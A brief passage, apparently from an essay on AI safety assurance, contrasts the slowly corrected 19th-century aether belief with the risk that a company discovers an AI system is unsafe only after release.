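This works only if failures become visible while there is still time to correct them. Bowkis and colleagues note that 19th-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, without good evidence. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected the mistake, and the delay was tolerable. A company that wrongly concluded that a powerful AI system was safe might discover its error only after release, when it could be too late to withdraw the system.
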